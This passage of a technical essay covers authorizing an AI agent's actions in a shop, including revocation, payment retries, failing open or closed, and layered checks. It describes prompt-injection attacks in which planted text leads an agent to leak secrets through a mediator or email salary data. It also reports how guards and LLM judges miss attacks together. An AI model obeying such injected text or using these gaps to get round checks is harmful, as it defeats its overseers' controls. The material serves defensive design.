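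| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because its provider refused some of the requests.)

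The first column isn't a fair test of judgement, because in many of those runs the agent had no way to discover the change. The third column is more informative. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but the other models did so in half of their runs or fewer. Notices worked well for the stronger models, and a shop should send them, but a notice can arrive after the model has issued its call. When the service checked authority in the same step as making the requested change, no unauthorized change went through, as the design guarantees.

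Such a refusal needn't end the work. In another test, agents had to fix software bugs and then publish the result, but the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system. A service that checked only the state of the code still published all 12 changes from GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models for which permission had been withdrawn, while a service that also checked the permission published none. In 11 of 12 cases, the agent then published to a test system for which it had separate permission, as its instructions allowed.

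### When approvals and orders are on different machines

Checking an approval and making the change in one indivisible step is easy when one database holds both the approvals and the orders. In a split system they sit on different machines, and a local lock cannot stop the policy layer from revoking an approval elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro therefore has the approval service issue a *reservation*, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact change to one version of a record. The service that makes the change uses up the reservation in the same step.

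This shrinks the gap but doesn't close it, because a reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the owner has revoked the approval behind it. If the reservation lasts T seconds and each clock is within e seconds of the true time, a change can happen up to T + 2e seconds after the approval service issued the reservation.

T can be short. When sixteen programs worked on different records, about 96% of changes finished within a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and nearly all within 300. But when they all worked on the same record, only one in each round succeeded, because its change moved the record to a new version and invalidated the other fifteen reservations. Tying an approval to the whole record also causes needless refusals. If someone corrects the customer's phone number, the refund needs a new approval even though the number doesn't affect it. The shop can avoid this by tying the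 approval only to the facts the refund depends on, such as the price, the returned items and the refunds already made.

### When the payment goes out and the reply is lost

Ana's shop can't include an outside payment company in its database transaction, so the enforcer can only record that it has used the approval, send the request and wait. If the company pays the 80 euros but the connection fails before its reply arrives, the enforcer can't distinguish this from a request that never reached the company.

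If the enforcer sends a new request, the customer may receive 160 euros. Single-use approvals don't prevent this if the shop treats the first attempt as a failure and issues a new approval. An idempotency key, which a payment service uses to detect repeated requests, helps only if the second request carries the same key. A request under a new approval usually has a new key, so the payment service treats it as a separate refund.

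Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, treat a retry as a question of authority. Their protocol would handle the refund as follows:

1. Just before sending, the enforcer checks the approval and the state of the order again. It reserves one refund and saves the exact request together with its key.
2. It sends the request. If a reply arrives, it records the result and closes the case.
3. If no reply arrives, it treats the refund as possibly paid. The reservation stays in use, so nobody can get another approval for the same refund.
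4. It asks the payment service what happened to the request with that key, or sends the identical request again under the same key. A service that supports such keys then returns the original result and doesn't pay again. If the repeated request differs in any way, the service rejects it.
5. The enforcer may give up the first attempt only when the payment service confirms that it has not paid and will reject the first request if it turns up late. The shop can then either release the reservation or pass it to one replacement request, but never both.

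The second half of step 5 is easy to forget. Suppose the first request is stuck in the network. At 10:01 the enforcer checks whether a refund exists, and the payment service correctly reports that none does. The shop sends a replacement at 10:02, and the stuck request arrives at 10:03. Tong and colleagues call the guarantee that this late request will be rejected a *delivery fence*.

A payment service can make that promise only if it has a stable identifier for each request, a way to cancel the request permanently, a reliable way to report its final state, and records kept long enough for the shop to finish its recovery. The email service Resend, which Tong and colleagues also tested, keeps these identifiers for only 24 hours. If a payment service lacks any of these four features, the refund stays marked as uncertain until a person resolves it with the payment company.

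Under the same protocol, the manager can stop the refund by withdrawing the approval before the enforcer saves the request for sending. After that, a withdrawal blocks any later approval but can't recall the request.

The enforcer should also report to the agent that the outcome is unknown and that the shop is looking into it. If the enforcer reports that the refund failed, the model may well propose another refund.

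### How AID-Guard performed

Tong and colleagues ran 210 trials in Stripe's test mode, which moves no real money. The trials covered valid payments, repeated requests, repeats with changed contents, duplicate deliveries, replacements, look-ups and attempts to bypass the system. All 210 ended as predicted. Stripe created exactly one payment in each trial that should have produced one and none in the bypass attempts. The trials used customer payments rather than refunds, but a lost reply causes the same problem for both.

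Thirty further trials confirmed and cancelled the same payment at the same moment. The cancellation took effect first every time, and nobody was charged. Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%, and they did not test what happens when the payment goes through first. Ten more trials simulated a crash after Stripe had cancelled a payment but before the cancellation was recorded locally. AID-Guard withheld a replacement until it had queried Stripe for the final state.

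In a separate test, a fully compromised agent directly submitted 44 attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark. Without protection, all 44 succeeded. AID-Guard blocked all 44 and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests. The list of permitted actions came from the benchmark's reference solutions, so the test shows that AID-Guard enforces a correct list but doesn't show that a shop could write one.

The same strict list also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the models completed. Each action had to match an entry exactly, and each entry could be used only once. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41 of 48 ordinary tasks without AID-Guard and 20 with it, while Qwen3 Max fell from 42 to 25. Most of the additional failures came from calls to a permitted function with slightly different arguments. Tong and colleagues describe the exact list as a stress test and don't recommend it as a default. In a later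 run, a looser list that fixed the type of each action and allowed three uses raised DeepSeek's score from 12 to 22 and Qwen's from 17 to 26. None of the 864 attack runs in that comparison caused harm.

The list causes this loss, not the retry rules, which a shop could adopt with a more flexible policy. The retry rules mainly add delay. AID-Guard added 3.9 seconds to a typical successful action, and recovering from a lost reply took 10 seconds on average. A customer waiting for a refund would hardly notice these delays, and the prototype was not built for speed.

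### Failing closed and failing open

If the policy layer doesn't respond, the enforcer has no decision to apply. It can *fail closed*, which means refusing calls until the policy layer responds again, or *fail open*, which means allowing them. Its form check still works but can't distinguish Ana from Ben, so failing open lets Ben issue refunds up to whatever ceiling the enforcer stores locally.

The case for failing open is that nearly all requests are legitimate. Suppose a wrong refund costs the shop 80 euros and a delayed one costs 2 euros in goodwill. If one request in a hundred is bad, allowing all hundred costs 80 euros and refusing them all costs 198 euros. With these invented numbers, failing open is cheaper as long as fewer than about 2.4% of requests are bad.

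The argument for failing closed is that an attacker can change this percentage. Someone who knows that the shop fails open can wait for an outage, or cause one by flooding the policy layer with requests, and then submit only bad refunds. The calculation therefore works only when nobody is trying to exploit the failure. It also leaves out that the shop can issue a delayed refund the next day but usually can't recover money sent to a thief.

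Pang and colleagues explain that services which depend on Zanzibar must fail closed, denying their users access when they can't get an answer from it. Google responded by making missing answers very rare. Zanzibar was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, which allows for about five minutes of failure a year, and few organizations could match that.

### Google's outage of June 2025

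A different Google system shows how much disruption failing closed can cause. Service Control checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorized, complies with policy and falls within the customer's *quota*, the amount of a service that the customer may use. On 12 June 2025 it began to crash around the world, and the outage disrupted online orders and payments for customers of Ventrata. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report for those customers.

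On 29 May Google had added a new quota check to Service Control. It rolled out the code region by region, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the rollout. On 12 June a policy with blank fields was inserted, in what Google's shorter incident report (2025) calls an invalid automated update. The policy reached every region within seconds. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

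Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had built an off switch for this check, and it had taken effect everywhere about 40 minutes after the outage began. Most regions recovered within two hours, but the largest took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because all the restarting programs queried the same database at once and overloaded it. Google's status page was also down, so its first public notice came about an hour late.

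Google restored service by manually failing open. It writes that requests went through again after it bypassed the offending check. In the full report, it promises to split Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that one broken check no longer blocks every request.

This is good evidence for failing open on quotas. If a quota check is off for three hours, some customers use more than they should, and Google can bill them for it. The report doesn't propose letting requests through when the system can't establish who may read a customer's files. The fault relevant to a split system is that an unimportant check and a vital one ran in the same program, so when the first crashed, the second went down too. Ana's shop should therefore run its limit on calls per minute separately from its check of the refund account. Some quotas still need to fail closed, such as the daily ceiling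 on refunds, which exists to limit theft.

Instead of failing open or closed, Service Control could have rejected the blank policy and kept using the previous one. Deliberately using outdated rules carries all the risks of a cached approval, but for an hour or so it is often better than refusing or allowing everything.

Google also promises to roll out policy data gradually, with time to detect mistakes. If it treated revocations the same way, a dismissed employee would keep access in the last region until the rollout was complete. The shop could use a fast route for withdrawing a person's rights, which is a routine change in a familiar format, and a slow route for new kinds of rules.

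### Reads, refunds and emergency stops

The harm from a wrong answer varies with the action, so a single setting for the whole enforcer will be wrong for some actions. Parakhin varies revocation in a similar way, with immediate notices for financial operations and looser checks for analytics.

| Action | Harm if wrongly allowed | Harm if wrongly refused | With no answer from the policy layer |
|---|---|---|---|
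| Read the delivery prices | None | The agent can't answer a simple question | Allow |
| Read a customer's address | A stranger may learn it for good | The customer waits | Use a recent approval briefly, then refuse |
| Pay a refund | The money is probably gone | The customer waits | Refuse, and keep the request for later |
| Stop all refunds | Refunds pause for no reason | Wrong payments continue | Allow |

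Refunds delayed by an outage need new decisions, because Ana's rights or the order may have changed. The enforcers should also wait for random, increasingly long periods between attempts. Otherwise they will all send requests at the same moment and may bring the policy layer down again, as happened in Google's largest region.

Unlike other actions, an emergency stop should work without a remote decision, because it takes power away from the agent. If the enforcer needed the policy layer's permission to stop, a broken or compromised policy layer could keep the payments running. Several people should be able to trigger the stop on the enforcer's own machine. Someone could misuse it to halt refunds, but the shop would lose time, not money. Restarting should require the full check.

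An order to stop can get lost, so it is safer for the enforcer to pay refunds only while it keeps receiving a signal to continue, and to stop after, say, 10 seconds without one. At one refund a second, it would pay at most 10 more after the signal ends. Google's off switch, once ready, took about 15 minutes to reach every region, and an enforcer working at the same rate would have paid 900 refunds in that time.

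Some refunds will already be on their way to the payment company when a stop takes effect, so the enforcer must keep checking whether they arrived.

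## Whether a second check adds protection

Ana's refund for order 4471 goes through a policy check and a form check, and the shop could add others, such as a second policy engine or a language model that reviews each call. The usual argument for more checks is *defence in depth*, which means using several protections so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends that agents have independent controls at different layers, each covering the failures of the others.

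The argument rests on four premises:

1. Each layer stops some bad actions.
2. The layers don't miss the same ones.
3. Adding a layer opens no new route to a bad action.
4. The extra refusals, delay and upkeep cost less than the harm they prevent.

### What a form check adds to a policy check

As an illustration, suppose the shop receives 10,000 well-formed refund requests, 100 of them unauthorized, and the policy layer wrongly allows 1% of the unauthorized ones. One unauthorized request then gets past the policy layer. The form check also accepts it because it is well formed, so the failure rate is still 1%.

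The form check is worth having for other reasons, such as stopping a refund of NaN that a badly written policy rule would allow. But it doesn't back up the policy check, because a backup has to be able to catch the same fault. In a shop with one of each, only the policy check protects against Ben.

To back up the policy check, the shop needs a second check of authority. Say the second check misses 10% of unauthorized requests. If its misses are unrelated to those of the first, 10% of 1% remains, or 0.1%. But suppose the second check is bound to repeat a fifth of the first one's misses. With m₁ and m₂ as the two miss rates and s as the shared fraction, the result is:

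```
remaining = m₁ × (s + (1 − s) × m₂)
          = 1% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)
          = 0.28%
```

That is still much better than 1%, but nearly three times what it would be if the checks were independent. Making the second check ten times as accurate would reduce the figure only to about 0.21%, because the shared misses account for 0.2%. Reducing the shared fraction from a fifth to a twentieth would reduce it to about 0.15%.

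### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers once relied on a similar assumption of independence in *N-version programming*, where separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently.

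Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

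Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and the shared faults found in a first analysis all appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make the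 same mistakes there.

The experiment used one small program, and most of the programmers had little work experience. Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. The experiment was also controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they accuse some supporters of N-version programming of misrepresenting their work. They had concluded only that a system may be less reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently, not that extra versions are useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail.

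Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 48 programs in three languages and found 429 inputs on which at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

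Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131. But much of that gain came from outvoting one poor program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173.

Either authorization check can block a refund without a majority vote, so a bad refund goes through only if both checks wrongly allow it. The relevant comparison is therefore with the joint failures in these experiments.

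### Text rules and language models

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on agent actions fail together. The test set contained 1,119 actions, 560 of which a check should have blocked. One check was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The table shows two of the pairs of checks.

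| Pair | Misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The shared fraction s in the earlier formula is close to what reliability engineers call the *beta factor*. Yang points out that the beta factor doesn't say how many layers a combination is worth, and proposes a measure that does. If g is the geometric mean of the checks' miss rates, then

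```
equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)
```

By this measure, the two language models together are worth about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules combined with one model are worth about 2.1. Using models from different companies made little difference.

A check's accuracy when used alone was a poor guide to how much protection it added. An extra set of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but it stopped no bad actions that any group of three models had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the bad actions when used alone, but it stopped two or three that each group of three models had missed.

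The good result for rules and models has limits. The standard rules missed 53% of the bad actions on cloud tasks they were not written for. On risky code collected by another team, the pairs of rules and models were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. Yang concludes that the main test detected no correlation between rules and models, which does not establish that they are independent.

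None of these experiments included an attacker who adapts to the checks. Even if each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. One who learned from the refusals would probably need fewer attempts. The shop should therefore limit repeated attempts as well as add checks.

### Components that both checks depend on

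If the shop adds a second policy engine, it will probably connect it to the systems it already has. A fault in any of those systems then affects both engines.

| Shared component | Fault | Result | A check that could still help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy source | Nobody wrote the rule that compares a refund with the price | Both allow the 150-euro refund for order 4471 | The payment service's own limit |
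| Identity provider | The login service gives Ben a token in Ana's name | Both treat Ben as Ana | A daily ceiling that applies to everyone |
| Code library | It compares amounts incorrectly | Both allow a refund of NaN | A strict schema checked by different code |
| Order database | It records the 80-euro price as 150 | Both allow 150 euros | The payment service's record of the charge |

For each of these faults the shared fraction is 1, so the second engine adds no protection against them, even if it runs on a separate machine and comes from a different company. It would still help if the first engine crashed in a way that let calls through, or if an attacker took over only that engine.

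The shop could ask two people to write the rules separately. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that both people would overlook some of the same cases. The two sets of rules would also diverge over time. A second check is likely to add more protection if it uses different facts, such as the warehouse's record of returned goods.

### When one approval lifts another limit

A second layer can also undo the protection of the first. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) reports a November 2026 case study of an agent that worked on small software tasks, some of which required it to send a status report to an approved service. In the attacks, text that the agent read during a task contained instructions such as to include a secret in the report or change a protected file.

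The agent had a *guard*, which examined each proposed tool call before it ran, and a *sandbox*, which restricted the files and network connections that the running tool could use. The sandbox blocked all outside connections, including those for legitimate reports, so when the guard and sandbox worked together, a third program called a *mediator* sent the approved requests from outside the sandbox.

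The table shows the larger of the two main tests. An attack counted as harmful if a secret leaked, a protected file changed or the agent contacted a forbidden service.

| Protection | Harmful attack runs | Ordinary runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard, sandbox and mediator | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, with a filter for secrets | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

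Combining the guard and the sandbox through the mediator was safer than using the guard alone but less safe than using the sandbox alone. The guard checked a request's destination but not its contents, so it approved requests that carried a secret to the approved service. The sandbox alone gave those requests no route out. The mediator let legitimate reports through again, but it also delivered the secrets by the same route.

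For network requests, the mediator changed the logic of the system:

```
two checks in series:  send if the guard allows and the sandbox allows
with the mediator:     send if the guard allows
```

Both checks still applied to files, and the second layer did help there. The guard alone let through two changes to protected files, while the guard and sandbox together let through none. The guard can check only the path named in the call, while the sandbox acts on the file that the path leads to.

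The remedy for the leaks was to check the contents of a request as well as its destination. The filter in the last row looked for complete lines from the secret file, so it missed a secret that appeared without the rest of its line. In a separate test, Singh and Srinivasa allowed only a few exact messages. This stopped both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate reports because the agent had written a line break differently. After they changed the rule to accept equivalent formats, both reports went through and both attacks still failed.

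These are small tests of one model with attacks written by hand. The 36 attack runs come from 18 tasks, each run twice, and the final test had only four runs. The tests don't provide general failure rates, but they do show that adding a layer can make a system less safe.

The shop could make the same mistake with its enforcer's ceiling of 1,000 euros per refund. To refund a 1,500-euro order, it might let the policy layer mark refunds as exempt from the ceiling. An attacker who took over the policy layer could then mark every refund as exempt. An exemption therefore needs approval from outside the policy layer, such as a manager's confirmation, which the enforcer verifies directly.

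### The price of extra refusals

When either of two checks can refuse a request, their false alarms add up. Of the 10,000 requests in the earlier example, 100 are unauthorized, and one of those gets past the first check. If a fifth of the misses are shared, the second check prevents 0.72 bad refunds on average. At the costs assumed earlier for an outage, 80 euros for a wrong refund and 2 euros for a delayed one, preventing them saves about 58 euros.

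If the second check also wrongly refuses 2% of the 9,900 legitimate requests, it delays 198 refunds, which costs 396 euros at 2 euros per delay. It saves more than it costs only if it wrongly refuses fewer than about 0.3% of them. For 1,000-euro refunds, the same check would save 720 euros, which is more than the delays would cost if each still cost 2 euros. The shop might therefore use a second policy check for large refunds only.

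A team can't assume that a false-alarm rate will stay the same. In Yang's tests, one language model raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in an early run. It raised 76 in a later run under different conditions, although the records list the same model version for both runs.

Some checks can also refer an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. One of Yang's models referred 47 of the 560 bad actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. A referral protects the shop only if the refund waits until somebody has looked at it.

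### Checking at the resource or at the centre

Where a check is placed affects how much protection it adds. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argue in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the help of the application at each end of a communication system. Checks along the way may improve performance, but they can't replace the checks at the ends.

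"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses copying a file from one computer to another as its main example. Even if the network checks every packet, a disk or a computer's memory can still corrupt the file. The safe method is to read the finished copy back from the disk, compute its checksum and compare it with the original's. Since the application needs this final check anyway, extra checks in the network only reduce how often it has to repeat the copy.

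A network at MIT checked data on each link between machines, and programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable. But one machine occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data internally, where no check applied. The swaps damaged parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to find the errors by comparing files with old printouts. The link checks worked, but they led programmers to leave out another check that was needed. A shop could make the same mistake by dropping a check at the payment service because it assumes the policy layer already does it.

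For refunds, the end-to-end argument supports a check by the payment service, because the money can't move without it. However, Saltzer and colleagues call the argument a guideline and warn that designers must identify the right end points. The payment service is the right end point for checking the amount and the account, but not Ana's permission or the returned goods, which only the shop's systems record.

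Payments also differ from file copies because the shop can't recover money sent to a thief by trying again. The final check has to happen before the money moves. Earlier checks therefore limit what an attacker can request, as well as improving performance.

The case for a central decision is that the shop can change a rule in one place instead of forty, which was its original reason for having a policy layer. If each tool ran its own check, it would also need access to the staff list, the order database and the warehouse's records.

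*The AnyLog Edge Data Fabric* (Shadmon, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) describes AnyLog, a system for industrial data that distributes shared access policies to many machines. The machine that owns the requested data enforces these policies and refuses access unless one allows it. This removes the need to contact a central server for each decision, but it doesn't add an independent check, because every machine applies the same policies.

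### Which checks belong where

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for a check, from the software next to the model to the service that carries out the action. Checks close to the resource are harder to avoid than checks close to the model, but they have less information about the task and why someone wants the action.

They illustrate this with an assistant asked to summarize a week's meetings. Text in one invitation tells it to email salary information to an outside address. A check in the agent software can detect that the email has nothing to do with the user's request, if it keeps track of where the text came from. A check around the email tool can detect only that the recipient is outside the company, which may be normal. The email service receives valid credentials and an outside address, so without more information it must either refuse all such emails or allow this one. But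 only the email service can stop a call that bypasses the agent software. The example was reasoned through, not tested in an experiment, but it matches the results for files in Singh and Srinivasa's study.

For the refund, the checks could be divided like this:

| Place | Checks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Does the call match what Ana typed? | It has her words and the customer's email |
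| Policy layer | Is the form valid? Do Ana's role and limit, the price, the account and the record of returned goods permit the refund? | It can combine facts from several systems |
| Enforcer | Is the form valid? Does the approval match the request? Is the refund within the fixed ceilings? | It holds the payment key |
| Payment service | Is the refund no larger than the charge, and is it going to the account that paid? | It has its own record and moves the money |

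The check in the agent software should only be able to refuse a call or ask Ana about it. Its approval can't be trusted, because an attacker who controls that software could fake it. The check is still useful as an extra chance to refuse a call. Ana never mentioned order 4502, so the check might catch the unwanted refund even if the warehouse had wrongly recorded the goods as returned.

The shop also has a real second check on the price and the account. The policy layer checks them against the shop's order database, and the payment service checks them against its own record of the charge. An error in one record doesn't automatically appear in the other.

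Ana's permission to make refunds has no such backup, because only the policy layer checks it. If someone gives Ben the wrong role, he can refund any returned order to the customer who paid for it, and every later check will pass. A second engine with the same staff list would also allow the refunds. Saltzer and colleagues point to banks, whose audits catch withdrawals from the wrong account as well as faults in the underlying software. The shop could send the manager a daily list of refunds by staff member. That wouldn't stop Ben's first refund, but the manager would see a warehouse worker's name on the list the next day.
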